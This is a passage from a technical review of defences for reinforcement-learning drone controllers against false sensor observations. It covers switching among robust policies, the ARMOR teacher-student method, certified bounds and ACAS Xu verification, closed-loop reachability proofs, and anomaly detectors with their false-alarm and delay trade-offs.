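It is also unclear how much the switching itself contributed. At every attack strength from 1.5 to 2.5, the policy trained with a 30% share scored best on the measure that the sampler uses. By that measure, always flying this policy would have been the best choice throughout the stronger attacks, but the main results do not compare it with switching. Other selection rules earned about as much reward as discounted sampling, although discounted sampling gave more conflict-free flights.

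### The feedback the sampler needs

A "success" in the sampler's record depends on how closely two critics' values match, not on whether the drone avoided an obstacle. Panda and Guo compare the nominal critic's values on the true observations with each robust critic's values on the false ones, again by Wasserstein distance. A policy's chance of a success is inversely proportional to this distance, so a policy with a distance of 4 has half the chance of one with a distance of 2.

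This comparison requires the true observations, which are available in a simulator but not to a drone under attack. If the drone had them, it could feed them to its ordinary policy and ignore the false ones.

Panda and Guo also trained the sampler before the test flights, on attacks whose strength rose from 0.5 to 2.5. The first stage alone lasted 800 steps, while a flight lasts at most 500. They do not say whether the sampler kept learning during the test flights or, if it did, where its feedback came from.

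With suitable feedback, the sampler could react much faster than this suggests, because a result loses almost 90% of its weight after ten further choices. But this also means that all past results for a policy together never weigh more than five new ones. The ranges of plausible success rates therefore stay wide, and the sampler keeps picking worse policies from time to time. This contradicts Panda and Guo's theorem that the chance of choosing the best policy approaches 100% under a steady attack. A few bad choices can matter, since the rear drone in the earlier example had only three seconds to start slowing down.

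A separate detector might substitute for the missing feedback, for example by comparing the critic's current values with those from normal flights. But an error that makes a dangerous gap look safe produces normal values, so the sampler would record successes while the drone flew towards its neighbour.

### Whether switching is "antifragile"

Panda and Guo call their design *antifragile*, a word the writer Nassim Taleb coined for things that gain from shocks, as bones grow stronger under load. An antifragile controller would fly better as a result of being attacked, whereas a robust one only limits how much performance it loses.

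Their formal definition is weaker. It requires the expected reward to improve over time in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks, and ordinary recovery can meet that condition. If an attack cuts the reward from 100 to 60, and the reward climbs back to 80 as the sampler finds a better policy, the reward has improved over time but is still lower than before the attack. Showing a gain would require comparing drones that had experienced an attack with identical drones that had not. Panda and Guo report no such comparison. In their simulations, stronger attacks moved the critic's values further from normal for every policy.

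Their theorem does not fill the gap. Under the theorem, the reward's rate of increase stays above zero in the limit of infinite time, which is impossible for a reward with a maximum. The proof differentiates both sides of an inequality, which is invalid because a quantity can be falling and still be above a rising line.

The sampler chooses among five finished policies and cannot improve any of them, so *adaptive* would be more accurate than *antifragile*. *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) also used *antifragile* for an early version of the curriculum method. The later titles of both papers omit the word.

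### Inferring the fault from past observations

ARMOR, designed by Dash and colleagues, gives the controller a memory. The controller flies a simulated four-rotor drone to a random point in open space, and it observes 12 numbers for position, velocity, tilt and heading, and rotation rates. Dash and colleagues published the work at the 2026 IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation and released the code.

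Training has two stages. In the first, a *teacher* network receives the observation and a description of the attack: which sensor is wrong, which numbers it affects, by how much and for how long. This is enough to recover the true values. For example, if the reported position along one axis is 45 m and the description gives an error of −5 m, the true position is 50 m. The teacher compresses its input into a summary of 20 numbers, with a measure of uncertainty. It also learns to identify the attacked sensor and to reconstruct its input, which helps keep the important information in the summary. A policy then learns to fly from the summary alone, using PPO.

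A real drone has no description of the attack, so the second stage trains a *student* network to do without one. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's summary from the last 200 observations. It also learns to make the policy choose the same action as it would with the teacher's summary. In flight, the student replaces the teacher and the policy stays the same.

The student can use this history to spot a drift. Suppose the reported position moves sideways by 1 m every second while the reported sideways velocity stays at zero. Each observation looks normal on its own, but the positions and velocities are inconsistent over several seconds.

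How much the student can infer depends on how long the 200 steps last, which Dash and colleagues do not specify. At 50 steps a second, they would cover only four seconds, while the simulated GPS errors last up to 60 seconds. Once every observation in the record comes from the attack, the record no longer shows a constant offset, although it still shows a continuing drift.

ARMOR also trained quickly. Under attack, the teacher's policy reached a reward of about 2,100 in fewer than 600,000 steps, and the student's policy converged at a similar speed. Adversarial training based on the method of Pinto and colleagues took almost 1.2 million steps. In normal flight, without attacks, ARMOR earned about the same reward as an ordinary PPO policy.

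### From one sensor to another

After training on all five kinds of sensor error described earlier, ARMOR completed an average of 88% of its missions (the five published rates average 87.4%), against 83% for adversarial training. There were no crashes with either method. Without the number of test flights, we can't tell whether a gap this small is more than chance. ARMOR had a clearer advantage when the GPS error grew slowly, with 81% success and no crashes, against 63% success and 18% crashes for adversarial training.

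The difference was much greater when Dash and colleagues trained each method on errors in one sensor and tested it on errors in others:

| Errors in training | Errors in the test | Adversarial training: success | Adversarial training: crashes | ARMOR: success | ARMOR: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
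| Gyroscope | GPS | 5% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5% | 80% | 55% | 8% |

This is the best evidence of transfer among the three designs, because a slow drift in position and a rapid oscillation in measured tilt are very different errors. Both errors still make the sensors disagree with one another, and this similarity may help the student.

The experiments do not show which part of ARMOR accounts for its performance against unseen attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that memory alone made policies more robust, but Dash and colleagues do not mention giving the adversarially trained policy the same 200 steps of history as ARMOR. An adversarially trained policy with that history would be a fairer comparison. Dash and colleagues also tested ARMOR without its encoder, but this removed the memory and the teacher's guidance together, so the test does not separate their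 effects.

The tests also define success loosely. A mission succeeds if the drone ends within 5 m of its goal, while the GPS errors range from 1 to 20 m, so a drone that did nothing to correct a 4 m error could still succeed. A crash means the drone exceeded preset safety limits, and the task includes no other aircraft to hit. The published figures are also hard to reconcile, because under GPS attacks ARMOR strayed from its ideal position by only 0.1 m on average, yet 13% of its missions failed without a crash. Dash and colleagues do not explain why.

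Performance fell to 50% and 55% when two sensors were wrong at once. Dash and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. Another likely reason is that the student has fewer accurate readings to compare against. The drop matters in practice because vibration can disturb the gyroscope and accelerometer together.

All the results come from one simulator and one model of drone. Dash and colleagues do not mention ordinary noise in the sensors that were not attacked. If those sensors gave nearly perfect readings, the student could use them to track the drone's movement much more accurately than a real drone could.

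Using ARMOR to keep aircraft apart would also require a way to check the positions of neighbouring aircraft. ARMOR can compare the drone's own sensors with one another, but a neighbour's broadcast position and velocity normally come from the same receiver. If that receiver is wrong, both values can be false and still agree.

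## What can be proved about a policy's response to bounded errors

A proof can cover every error up to a stated size, including errors that nobody has tested or used in an attack. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed calculation, and a computer can work out limits on its outputs for a whole range of inputs. The value of a proof depends on the size of that range, whether the proof covers one decision or a whole flight, and how well the aircraft model matches the real aircraft.

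### From a range of inputs to a range of outputs

Suppose a tiny network estimates the value of holding speed behind a neighbour. Its only input is the gap $g$, in hundreds of metres. The first layer has two neurons, and the second combines them:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,3-g), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,2-g), \qquad Q_{\text{hold}} = h_2 - 2h_1$$

The function $\max(0,z)$, called a *rectified linear unit* or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At an apparent gap of 230 m, the neurons output 0.7 and 0, so the value is −1.4.

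If the gap may be wrong by up to 60 m, the true gap is between 170 and 290 m. *Interval bounds* carry the ends of this range through the network one layer at a time:

- $3-g$ lies between 0.1 and 1.3, and so does $h_1$.
- $2-g$ lies between −0.9 and 0.3, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.3.
- The output is at least 0 − 2 × 1.3 = −2.6 and at most 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1.

No gap in the range produces either of these outputs. The first neuron reaches 1.3 only at 170 m, where the second outputs 0.3 rather than 0, so the lowest true value is −2.3. The calculation treats the neurons as independent, although both depend on the same gap. The calculated range is still *sound*, meaning that it always contains the true range, but it is wider than necessary. In a deep network, the excess width builds up from layer to layer.

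Better methods preserve the dependence by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If its input $z$ can be anything from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, its output lies between

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

For the second neuron, $l$ is −0.9, $u$ is 0.3 and the slope is 0.25. The computer can now add the lines for both neurons before it looks for the worst gap.

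| Largest error in the gap | True range of the value | Interval bounds | Straight-line bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −1.60 to −1.20 | −1.60 to −1.20 | −1.60 to −1.20 |
| 60 m | −2.30 to −0.20 | −2.60 to 0.10 | −2.53 to −0.20 |
| 100 m | −2.70 to 0 | −3.40 to 0.70 | −3.16 to 0.51 |

With a 10 m budget, neither neuron can switch between zero and a positive output, so both methods are exact. With a 60 m budget one neuron can switch, and with a 100 m budget both can. The bounds then allow values above zero, which this network cannot produce.

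### Taking the action with the best guaranteed value

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned such bounds into a defence that runs alongside the controller. It starts with a deep Q-network, which learns from accurate observations to estimate the value of each available action. Normally the controller takes the action with the highest value for the reported observation $\hat s$. The defence, called CARRL, considers every true state $s$ that could lie behind that observation. It calculates a guaranteed lower bound on each action's value over all of them and takes the action whose bound is highest:

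$$a = \arg\max_{a'} Q_l(\hat s, a'), \qquad Q_l(\hat s,a') \le \min_{s \in B(\hat s)} Q(s,a')$$

With straight-line bounds, the calculation is quick. Each action has a line $c + A_1 s_1 + A_2 s_2 + \dots$ that lies below the network's value throughout the permitted range. If entry $i$ can be wrong by $\epsilon_i$, the lowest point of this line is

$$Q_l = c + \sum_i A_i \hat s_i - \sum_i \epsilon_i |A_i|$$

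Unlike Zongo and colleagues' single-gradient estimate, this bound cannot miss the worst case, although it may be too pessimistic.

In the small example, suppose slowing down has a value of −2 at every gap. The ordinary rule holds speed, because holding speed has a value of −1.4. With a 10 m budget, CARRL also holds speed, because the worst value is −1.6. With a 60 m budget, the bound for holding speed falls to −2.53, so CARRL slows down. Loose bounds can make CARRL too cautious. If slowing down had a value of −2.4, CARRL would still slow down with the 60 m budget, even though the true worst value of holding speed is −2.3.

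The extended version, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), adds a certificate that limits how much value the chosen action can lose compared with the best action for the unknown true state. It equals the highest upper bound on any action's value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's value. In the 60 m example, that is −0.2 − (−2) = 1.8. The controller can calculate it from the current observation, whereas Panda and colleagues' certificate requires a run under the attack.

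However, all of these values are the network's estimates. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the true value function. If the network overrates an action, CARRL's bound is valid for the network's estimate but may not hold for the action's true value.

#### Tests with pedestrians, a pole and a video game

In the main test, a simulated robot moved at 1 m/s towards a goal and chose among 11 heading changes of up to 30° to avoid another moving agent. Its network had two layers of 64 neurons. An adversary shifted the other agent's reported position by up to 0.23 m along each axis, using one gradient step to steer the robot towards the action the network rated worst.

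The ordinary controller collided much more often as the errors grew. With CARRL, collisions fell as the defence's budget increased. The reward improved up to a budget of about 0.1 m but dropped sharply beyond about 0.2 m, because the robot became too cautious. With a budget of 2 m, it moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

Lütjens and colleagues suggest that a wide budget includes states far from the training data, where the network's values are unreliable. They add that even a perfect value function could make the robot flee or freeze if every action might lead to a collision. Loose bounds also contribute at large budgets, but they hardly mattered below 0.1 m, where a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99% of the time.

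The second test was cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole for up to 200 time steps. In the 2019 version, random errors reduced the ordinary controller's average from 199 steps to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180. In the 2020 version, deliberately chosen errors reduced it from 200 to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200. Larger budgets again made performance worse. In the video game Pong, where the adversary moved the ball's image by up to seven pixels, the best budget was close to the size of the actual error, which an operator would not know in advance.

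The bounds can be computed fast enough for use in flight. On a desktop processor, each decision in the pedestrian test took 1.85 ms with them and 0.30 ms without, and the delivery drone has a full second for each decision. But no drone flew in either study, and Lütjens and colleagues left tests on robot hardware to future work. The errors were also fairly small. In the runs they illustrate, the two agents touched when their centres were 1 m apart, so a 0.23 m error is less than a quarter of the collision distance. By comparison, 60 m is more than half of the NMAC distance.

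The delivery drone's policy outputs action probabilities rather than values. For such policies, Everett and colleagues describe a version of their method that bounds the score from which each probability is computed. These scores reflect how strongly the policy prefers each action, not how much reward the action will earn, so the limit on lost value no longer applies.

### Exact proofs and the ACAS Xu networks

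Exact verification removes the looseness by splitting the problem into cases. With the 60 m budget, only the second neuron of the small network can switch, at a gap of 200 m. The value is exactly $g-4$ below 200 m and $2g-6$ above it. Checking both cases gives the true range of −2.3 to −0.2. But each additional neuron that can switch may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could require $2^{300}$ cases. Practical solvers avoid most of these splits, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

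The best-known test of exact verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to a new family of systems intended to improve on the one that large airliners must carry today. ACAS Xu looks up the best turn in a table. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the table takes more than 2 GB of memory, which is too much for older aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives their total size as about 3 MB.

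Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs: the distance, direction and relative heading of the other aircraft, and the two speeds. The system selects a network according to its previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The output is a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The networks were trained to copy a table, without reinforcement learning, but their task is close to that of a separation policy.

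*Reluplex* introduced an exact solver and applied it to these networks. A typical property requires the system to order a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) used the solver to check regions of the input space within which the instruction should not change. It proved 125 regions safe from every wrong instruction and another 52 safe from particular ones. A false observation cannot change the instruction if it lies in the same one of those 125 regions as the true state.

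These proofs still cover only one decision at a time. A system can order a turn whenever it should and still turn too late, or reverse the turn a few seconds later. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety proof must include the aircraft's motion, and gives such proofs for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X.

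### From one decision to a whole flight

A *closed-loop* proof calculates every command the controller might give, every state the aircraft might reach as a result, every command that might follow, and so on. If none of these states is unsafe, the whole trajectory is safe.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this for the 45 networks by working backwards from collisions. They rounded each relative position, speed and heading to a grid before passing it to the network, so they could run the network on every possible input. They also made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate turns, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed.

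Even so, the search usually found a near miss in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same way without the rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back into that path. Such failures are hard to find by chance. In 150 million random simulations of aircraft at the same height, every near miss involved an avoiding aircraft slower than 138 m/s, but the systematic search found one at 269 m/s.

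Bak and Tran proved the system safe when its own aircraft flew at 305–366 m/s, far faster than any delivery drone. The proof applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions once a second. Rounding moves a relative position by up to 38 m along each axis, but always to the centre of its grid square. An adversary could choose a different error, so the proof does not show that the system tolerates all errors of up to 38 m along each axis.

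#### Adding false observations to the loop

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, included observation errors directly. For each starting state $x_0$, they calculate the smallest safety margin that any permitted sequence of errors $e$ can produce:

$$V(x_0)=\min_{e}\;\min_{0\le t\le T}\; \ell\big(x(t)\big)$$

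Here $\ell$ is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero or negative when it is not. If $V(x_0)$ is positive, the vehicle stays safe until time $T$. This holds for any pattern of errors over time, including jumps, constant offsets and slow drifts, as long as the errors stay within the limit. None of the training methods described earlier provides this guarantee.

In the first example, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a short formula converts these estimates into steering commands. The proof holds for error limits that cover 99.68% of the network's errors on a set of simulated images. When the limits were widened to cover 99.7%, the worst errors could take the aircraft off the runway, although other settings of the steering formula remained safe.

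In the second example, a rover steers with a neural network while its position estimate drifts by up to 0.1 m along each axis every second. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover could drive safely before correcting the drift. They also simulated the planner that the network imitates, with 10,000 random runs from each starting state, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe states.

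The method stores its results on a grid with one axis for each number in the state and about 100 points along each axis. The taxiing aircraft needs three numbers, so its grid has about a million points. Two drones on a flat map need at least five numbers (relative position, relative heading and two speeds), which takes about ten billion points. A grid for the 36 numbers in Zongo and colleagues' observation would be far too large to compute.

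#### The largest systems that current tools can handle

Other tools avoid the grid by enclosing the reachable states in a simple shape at each step. The enclosure loosens over time, just as interval bounds loosen from layer to layer, because a box around a rotated box is larger than the original. Lin and colleagues compared their method with one such tool on a simpler rover problem. The region that the tool could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs after 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds.

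Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this loosening by calculating straight-line bounds for the vehicle's motion as well as for the network. Their tool, CLIPPER, links the steps to track how later states depend on earlier ones, and splits the range of states where the bounds are too loose. They compared six tools on 12 standard problems. The requirements appeared to hold in eight of these, and CLIPPER proved six, more than any other tool.

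None of the six tools could prove that a 12-state quadrotor would reach its target height within five seconds. For a 12-state aeroplane, CLIPPER took 14.6 seconds to calculate the possible states over a two-second period, but the controller did not meet its requirements, so it could not be certified. Proof times also vary greatly between tools. For a simple car model with a 500-neuron controller, the fastest tool took 13 seconds and the slowest took four and a half hours.

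| System | Span of the proof | Observation errors covered | Controller | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, fast aircraft only (Bak and Tran) | Whole encounter | None | 45 networks, each 6 layers of 50 neurons | 32 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft (Lin and colleagues) | 20 s | Limits covering 99.68% of test errors | Short formula | Up to 2 s |
| Rover (Lin and colleagues) | 5 s | Growing with time | Neural network | About 30 minutes |
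| Attitude control (Akinwande and colleagues) | 3 s | None | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 3.5 s |
| Quadrotor (Akinwande and colleagues) | 5 s attempted | None | 3 layers of 64 neurons | No proof |

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2026 edition of an annual competition, in which four tools were applied to 12 problems of this kind. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) analyses a quadrotor with bounded changes to its state, but it uses a simplified six-number model and a network of two 32-neuron layers that imitates a conventional planner. None of these closed-loop proofs covers a policy trained by reinforcement learning that keeps several drones apart when their reported positions are false.

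### Budgets that are too small or too large

In the small example, the apparent gap is 230 m. With an error budget of 10 m, holding speed is provably better than slowing down at every true gap from 220 to 240 m. If the error is instead 60 m and the true gap is 170 m, holding speed is worth −2.3 and slowing down −2, so the drone makes the wrong choice. The proof is still correct, because it covers only gaps from 220 to 240 m. It would also hold for a second network with identical values in that range and completely different ones at 170 m.

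A closed-loop proof also holds only while every error stays within the budget. One larger error can move the aircraft into a state from which the proof no longer guarantees safety, even if all later errors are within the budget.

The budget therefore has to come from real measurements, and rare errors matter. For a sensor with normally distributed errors, Everett and colleagues suggest a budget of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of readings. If a drone makes one decision a second, its sensor error would exceed that budget about three times a minute. In cities, large satellite positioning errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Gutierrez and colleagues found an error of 206 m, more than three times the 60 m budget.

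A larger budget covers more errors but may leave no acceptable action. Suppose the reported positions of all three aircraft put one neighbour 200 m ahead of a drone and another 200 m behind it. If each position can be wrong by 10 m along the route, both gaps are at least 180 m and the drone has room to respond. If each can be wrong by 60 m, either gap may be only 80 m, so an NMAC may already be happening. Speeding up could shrink the front gap, slowing down could shrink the rear gap, and holding speed might correct neither. CARRL would still choose the action with the highest bound, but no action would guarantee separation.

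Tighter bounds cannot solve this problem because the observation is consistent with the dangerous states. Only wider spacing or another source of information would help. Control barrier functions, which can override unsafe actions in flight, have a similar limit. Lin and colleagues note that a version designed for measurement errors may not exist if the errors are too large.

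## Detecting observations outside the training distribution

A proof that assumes bounded errors no longer applies once an error exceeds the bound, and a trained policy becomes unpredictable once its observations stop resembling its training data. A *detector* is meant to reveal when either happens. It runs alongside the policy, gives each observation or short series of observations an anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

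Training rarely covers everything a drone may legitimately meet. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the conditions that engineers designed a system for from the smaller set that its model learned. The light aeroplane in the earlier example, flying at 60 m/s, may be lawful traffic that training never covered. A model may also fail to learn something that its training data did include, and a detector that flags unfamiliar data will miss this gap.

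Detectors differ mainly in what they measure. Some compare the observation with the training data, and others measure the policy's uncertainty. A detector can also compare the next observation with a prediction of it, or one sensor's readings with another's.

### Comparing observations with training data

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an observation lies from the training average, in standard deviations, while accounting for entries that normally vary together. Suppose neighbours' speeds in training averaged 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 4 m/s. The aeroplane's speed is then ten standard deviations from the average, which would exceed almost any threshold. The false 234 m gap from the earlier example would not be flagged, because such distances are common in training.

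A series of readings contains more information than one. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, describe a detector that needs only two statistics for each entry of the observation:

1. Take the last ten readings, $x_1$ to $x_{10}$.
2. Calculate their average, which moves if the overall level shifts.
3. Calculate how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\Big)$$

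4. Score the two numbers with an *isolation forest* trained on earlier runs. The forest splits the data repeatedly at random values, and an unusual point ends up alone after few splits.

The constants $s$ and $\sigma$ set the scale and sensitivity. The similarity is close to $s$ when the readings are steady and close to zero after a jump. The final score is the average over all entries, so an anomaly in one of the 36 entries in Zongo and colleagues' observation might barely change it.

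Aljaafari and colleagues compared DEEDEE with DEXTER, an earlier detector that calculates 794 statistics for each entry. Training took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE and 20 minutes for DEXTER, and they based their figure of about 600 times less computation on this difference. They measured accuracy by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal step higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

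DEEDEE averaged 0.86 and DEXTER 0.81 in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with a robot arm, when random noise that persisted from step to step disturbed the observations. DEEDEE led by about 0.09 when the noise disturbed the motion itself. But DEXTER did slightly better, with 0.79 against 0.76, in further tests with altered actions, body weights and forces. None of these tests involved an adversary or a drone.

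### Measuring the policy's uncertainty

Networks that start from different random weights usually produce similar outputs where training data was plentiful, because training corrected their errors there, but they often disagree elsewhere. Suppose five critics estimate the value of holding speed in a familiar scene at −1.3, −1.4, −1.4, −1.4 and −1.5. In an unfamiliar scene, their estimates are −0.2, −0.9, −1.6, −2.8 and −4.0. The standard deviation rises from about 0.06 to 1.4, and the detector raises an alarm.

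Uncertainty-based detection works better for rare situations than for changed conditions. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) tested an uncertainty-based detector on a simulated four-legged robot. The detector scored 0.88 at recognising states that had been rare in training. When the researchers changed the strength of the robot's joints, it scored 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

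Because unfamiliar observations are often harmless, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two warning signs: several unfamiliar observations in a row and high uncertainty about the next action. The work concerns robots that learn by imitation and does not cover adversaries or drones. Neither sign is likely to appear when a false 234 m gap makes the scene look ordinary.

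### Predicting the next observation

A third kind of detector learns how observations normally follow one another. If the delivery drone reports that it is 1,000 m along its route and holds its speed at 20 m/s, the detector predicts 1,020 m for the next second. A report of 1,080 m then reveals the 60 m jump described earlier. But the next prediction starts from 1,080 m, so the detector can catch a constant error only when it first appears.

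Prashant and colleagues use five networks to reconstruct each new state from the previous one. Their detector raises an alarm if all five networks' reconstruction errors exceed a threshold. To set the threshold, they sort the errors from normal operation and take the value a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. They say that their method guarantees a chosen detection rate, which is meant to be 95% when $\delta = 0.05$.

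But this calibration uses only normal data, which cannot show how large the errors will be under an attack. The guarantee therefore also assumes that abnormal errors are at least as large as normal ones. The threshold is so low that 95% of normal errors exceed it. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, and they try to reduce them by requiring all five networks to agree. Even then, if the networks' errors were independent, all five would exceed the threshold on $0.95^5$, or 77%, of normal steps. Requiring agreement also weakens the guarantee, because abnormal errors that resembled normal ones would also trigger an alarm only 77% of the time.

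Their experiments, which again involved no adversary or drone, are more informative than the guarantee. In each of four simulated tasks, they ran 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 episodes with changed physics, and 500 episodes with disturbed actions. The detector scored between 0.76 and 0.88, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 for the best alternative in each task.

### Checking one sensor against another

A GNSS receiver can check its own measurements if it has enough satellites. It has four unknowns to calculate, three coordinates and its clock error. With four satellites, it can normally find a position that fits every measured distance, even if one is wrong. A fifth satellite makes a check possible. In the notation of Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, the discrepancy for satellite $i$, its *residual*, is

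$$\delta_i = \kappa_i - \lVert P - S_i\rVert - b$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is the measured distance to satellite $i$, $S_i$ is that satellite's position, and $P$ and $b$ are the receiver's estimated position and clock error (expressed as a distance). If one distance is 75 m too long, as it was for Peretic and colleagues' stationary car, no position fits all five distances and the residuals grow. With six satellites, the receiver can leave out one satellite at a time to find the faulty measurement.

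The residuals show only whether the distances agree with each other, so they are as small as in normal flight if every distance fits the same false position. Small drones can run checks of signal strength and frequency, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) rates these checks as ineffective against stealthy spoofing. It rates comparison with inertial sensors or cameras as more effective but more demanding. Inertial position estimates drift, and cameras need visible features.

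Slow errors can also defeat the comparison with inertial sensors. Suppose the inertial sensors are accurate, and a simple filter moves its position estimate a fifth of the way towards each GNSS report. A sudden 60 m error creates a 60 m discrepancy between the filter's prediction and the report. If the error instead grows by 1 m every second, the discrepancy $d$ follows

$$d_{t+1} = 0.8\,d_t + 1$$

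and levels off at 5 m. After a minute, the report is 60 m wrong and the filter's estimate is 56 m wrong, but the discrepancy has never exceeded 5 m. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same weakness in detectors of this kind, which respond well to abrupt offsets but stay silent for a long time under slow drift.

Adding up small discrepancies helps. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, subtracts an allowance $c$ for normal variation at each step and accumulates the rest:

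$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + d_t - c)$$

With an allowance of 2 m and an alarm threshold of 30 m, this detects the 1 m/s drift after about 17 seconds, when the report is 17 m wrong. But a drift of 0.4 m/s produces a discrepancy of at most 2 m, which the allowance cancels. The report's error then reaches 60 m in two and a half minutes without triggering the alarm.

### Good scores and late alarms

A detector can separate normal from abnormal data well and still raise the alarm too late. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task with eight numbers in each observation. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs and tested each anomaly in 20 runs of up to 500 steps. Each anomaly began at step 166, leaving at most 334 steps to detect it.

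| Detector | Average AUROC | Normal steps above a threshold that catches 95% of abnormal steps | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of the training data | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
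| Divergence of similar trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The detector with the best AUROC had the longest delay. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score in a separate set of normal data, so it rarely raised a false alarm but often didn't detect the anomaly until late in the run. Each delay in the table was measured at that detector's own threshold. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of abnormal steps, even the best detectors would raise an alarm on more than a third of normal steps.

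Delayed observations were particularly hard to detect. The researchers replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier, which had been normal at the time, and no detector scored above 0.70.

Mittag and colleagues also warn that scores can change naturally during a run. The detector based on diverging trajectories scored 0.90 when they compared abnormal steps with earlier normal ones, but only 0.54 when they compared the same steps in normal and abnormal runs. It had mostly detected that the landing was further along. Drone tests also need to compare the same steps across runs, because cruising and descending produce different observations.

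The benchmark used only one policy and included no adversary or drone. The researchers added the five observation anomalies to existing recordings, so the policy never reacted to them.

### False alarms during a 20-minute flight

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low. But a detector that checks once a second for 20 minutes makes 1,200 checks. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal flight is

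$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%$$

With 5,000 such flights a day, about 3,500 would have a false alarm. If one flight in 10,000 was attacked and the detector caught every attack, about 7,000 flights would still have false alarms for each flight attacked. To limit false alarms to one flight in 100, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be about 1 in 120,000.

Waiting for several alarms in a row cuts false alarms sharply, but the drone flies 20 m each second it waits. The table gives the distance flown since the first false observation.

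| Alarms in a row needed | Normal flights with a false alarm | Distance if every check detects the attack | Average distance if each check has a 50% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0 m | 20 m |
| 2 | About 1 in 830 | 20 m | 100 m |
| 3 | About 1 in 830,000 | 40 m | 260 m |

In the earlier example of one drone closing on another, the rear drone had three seconds to start slowing down. If the detector raises an alarm at every check, waiting for three alarms in a row takes two of those seconds. If it has a 50% chance of raising an alarm at each check, three in a row take 13 seconds on average, by which time the drones would already be too close.

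In practice, false alarms also tend to come in bursts, because a reflection from a tall building can last for many seconds. If they come in bursts of ten, at the same overall rate of 0.1%, only about 11% of flights have a false alarm. But requiring three alarms in a row hardly reduces that number, since every burst contains three in a row.

### Tests on drone policies

Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the detection of adversarial attacks on a simulated drone. A policy trained with DDPG steered a quadcopter around obstacles using depth images. The attack altered these images for five consecutive steps, starting at a random moment, and the share of completed courses fell from 97% to 35%. However, the 97% included help from a separate rule that pushed the drone away from obstacles, and the researchers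 switched this rule off during the attacks. Without the rule or any attacks, the drone completed 80% of courses, which is the fairer baseline.

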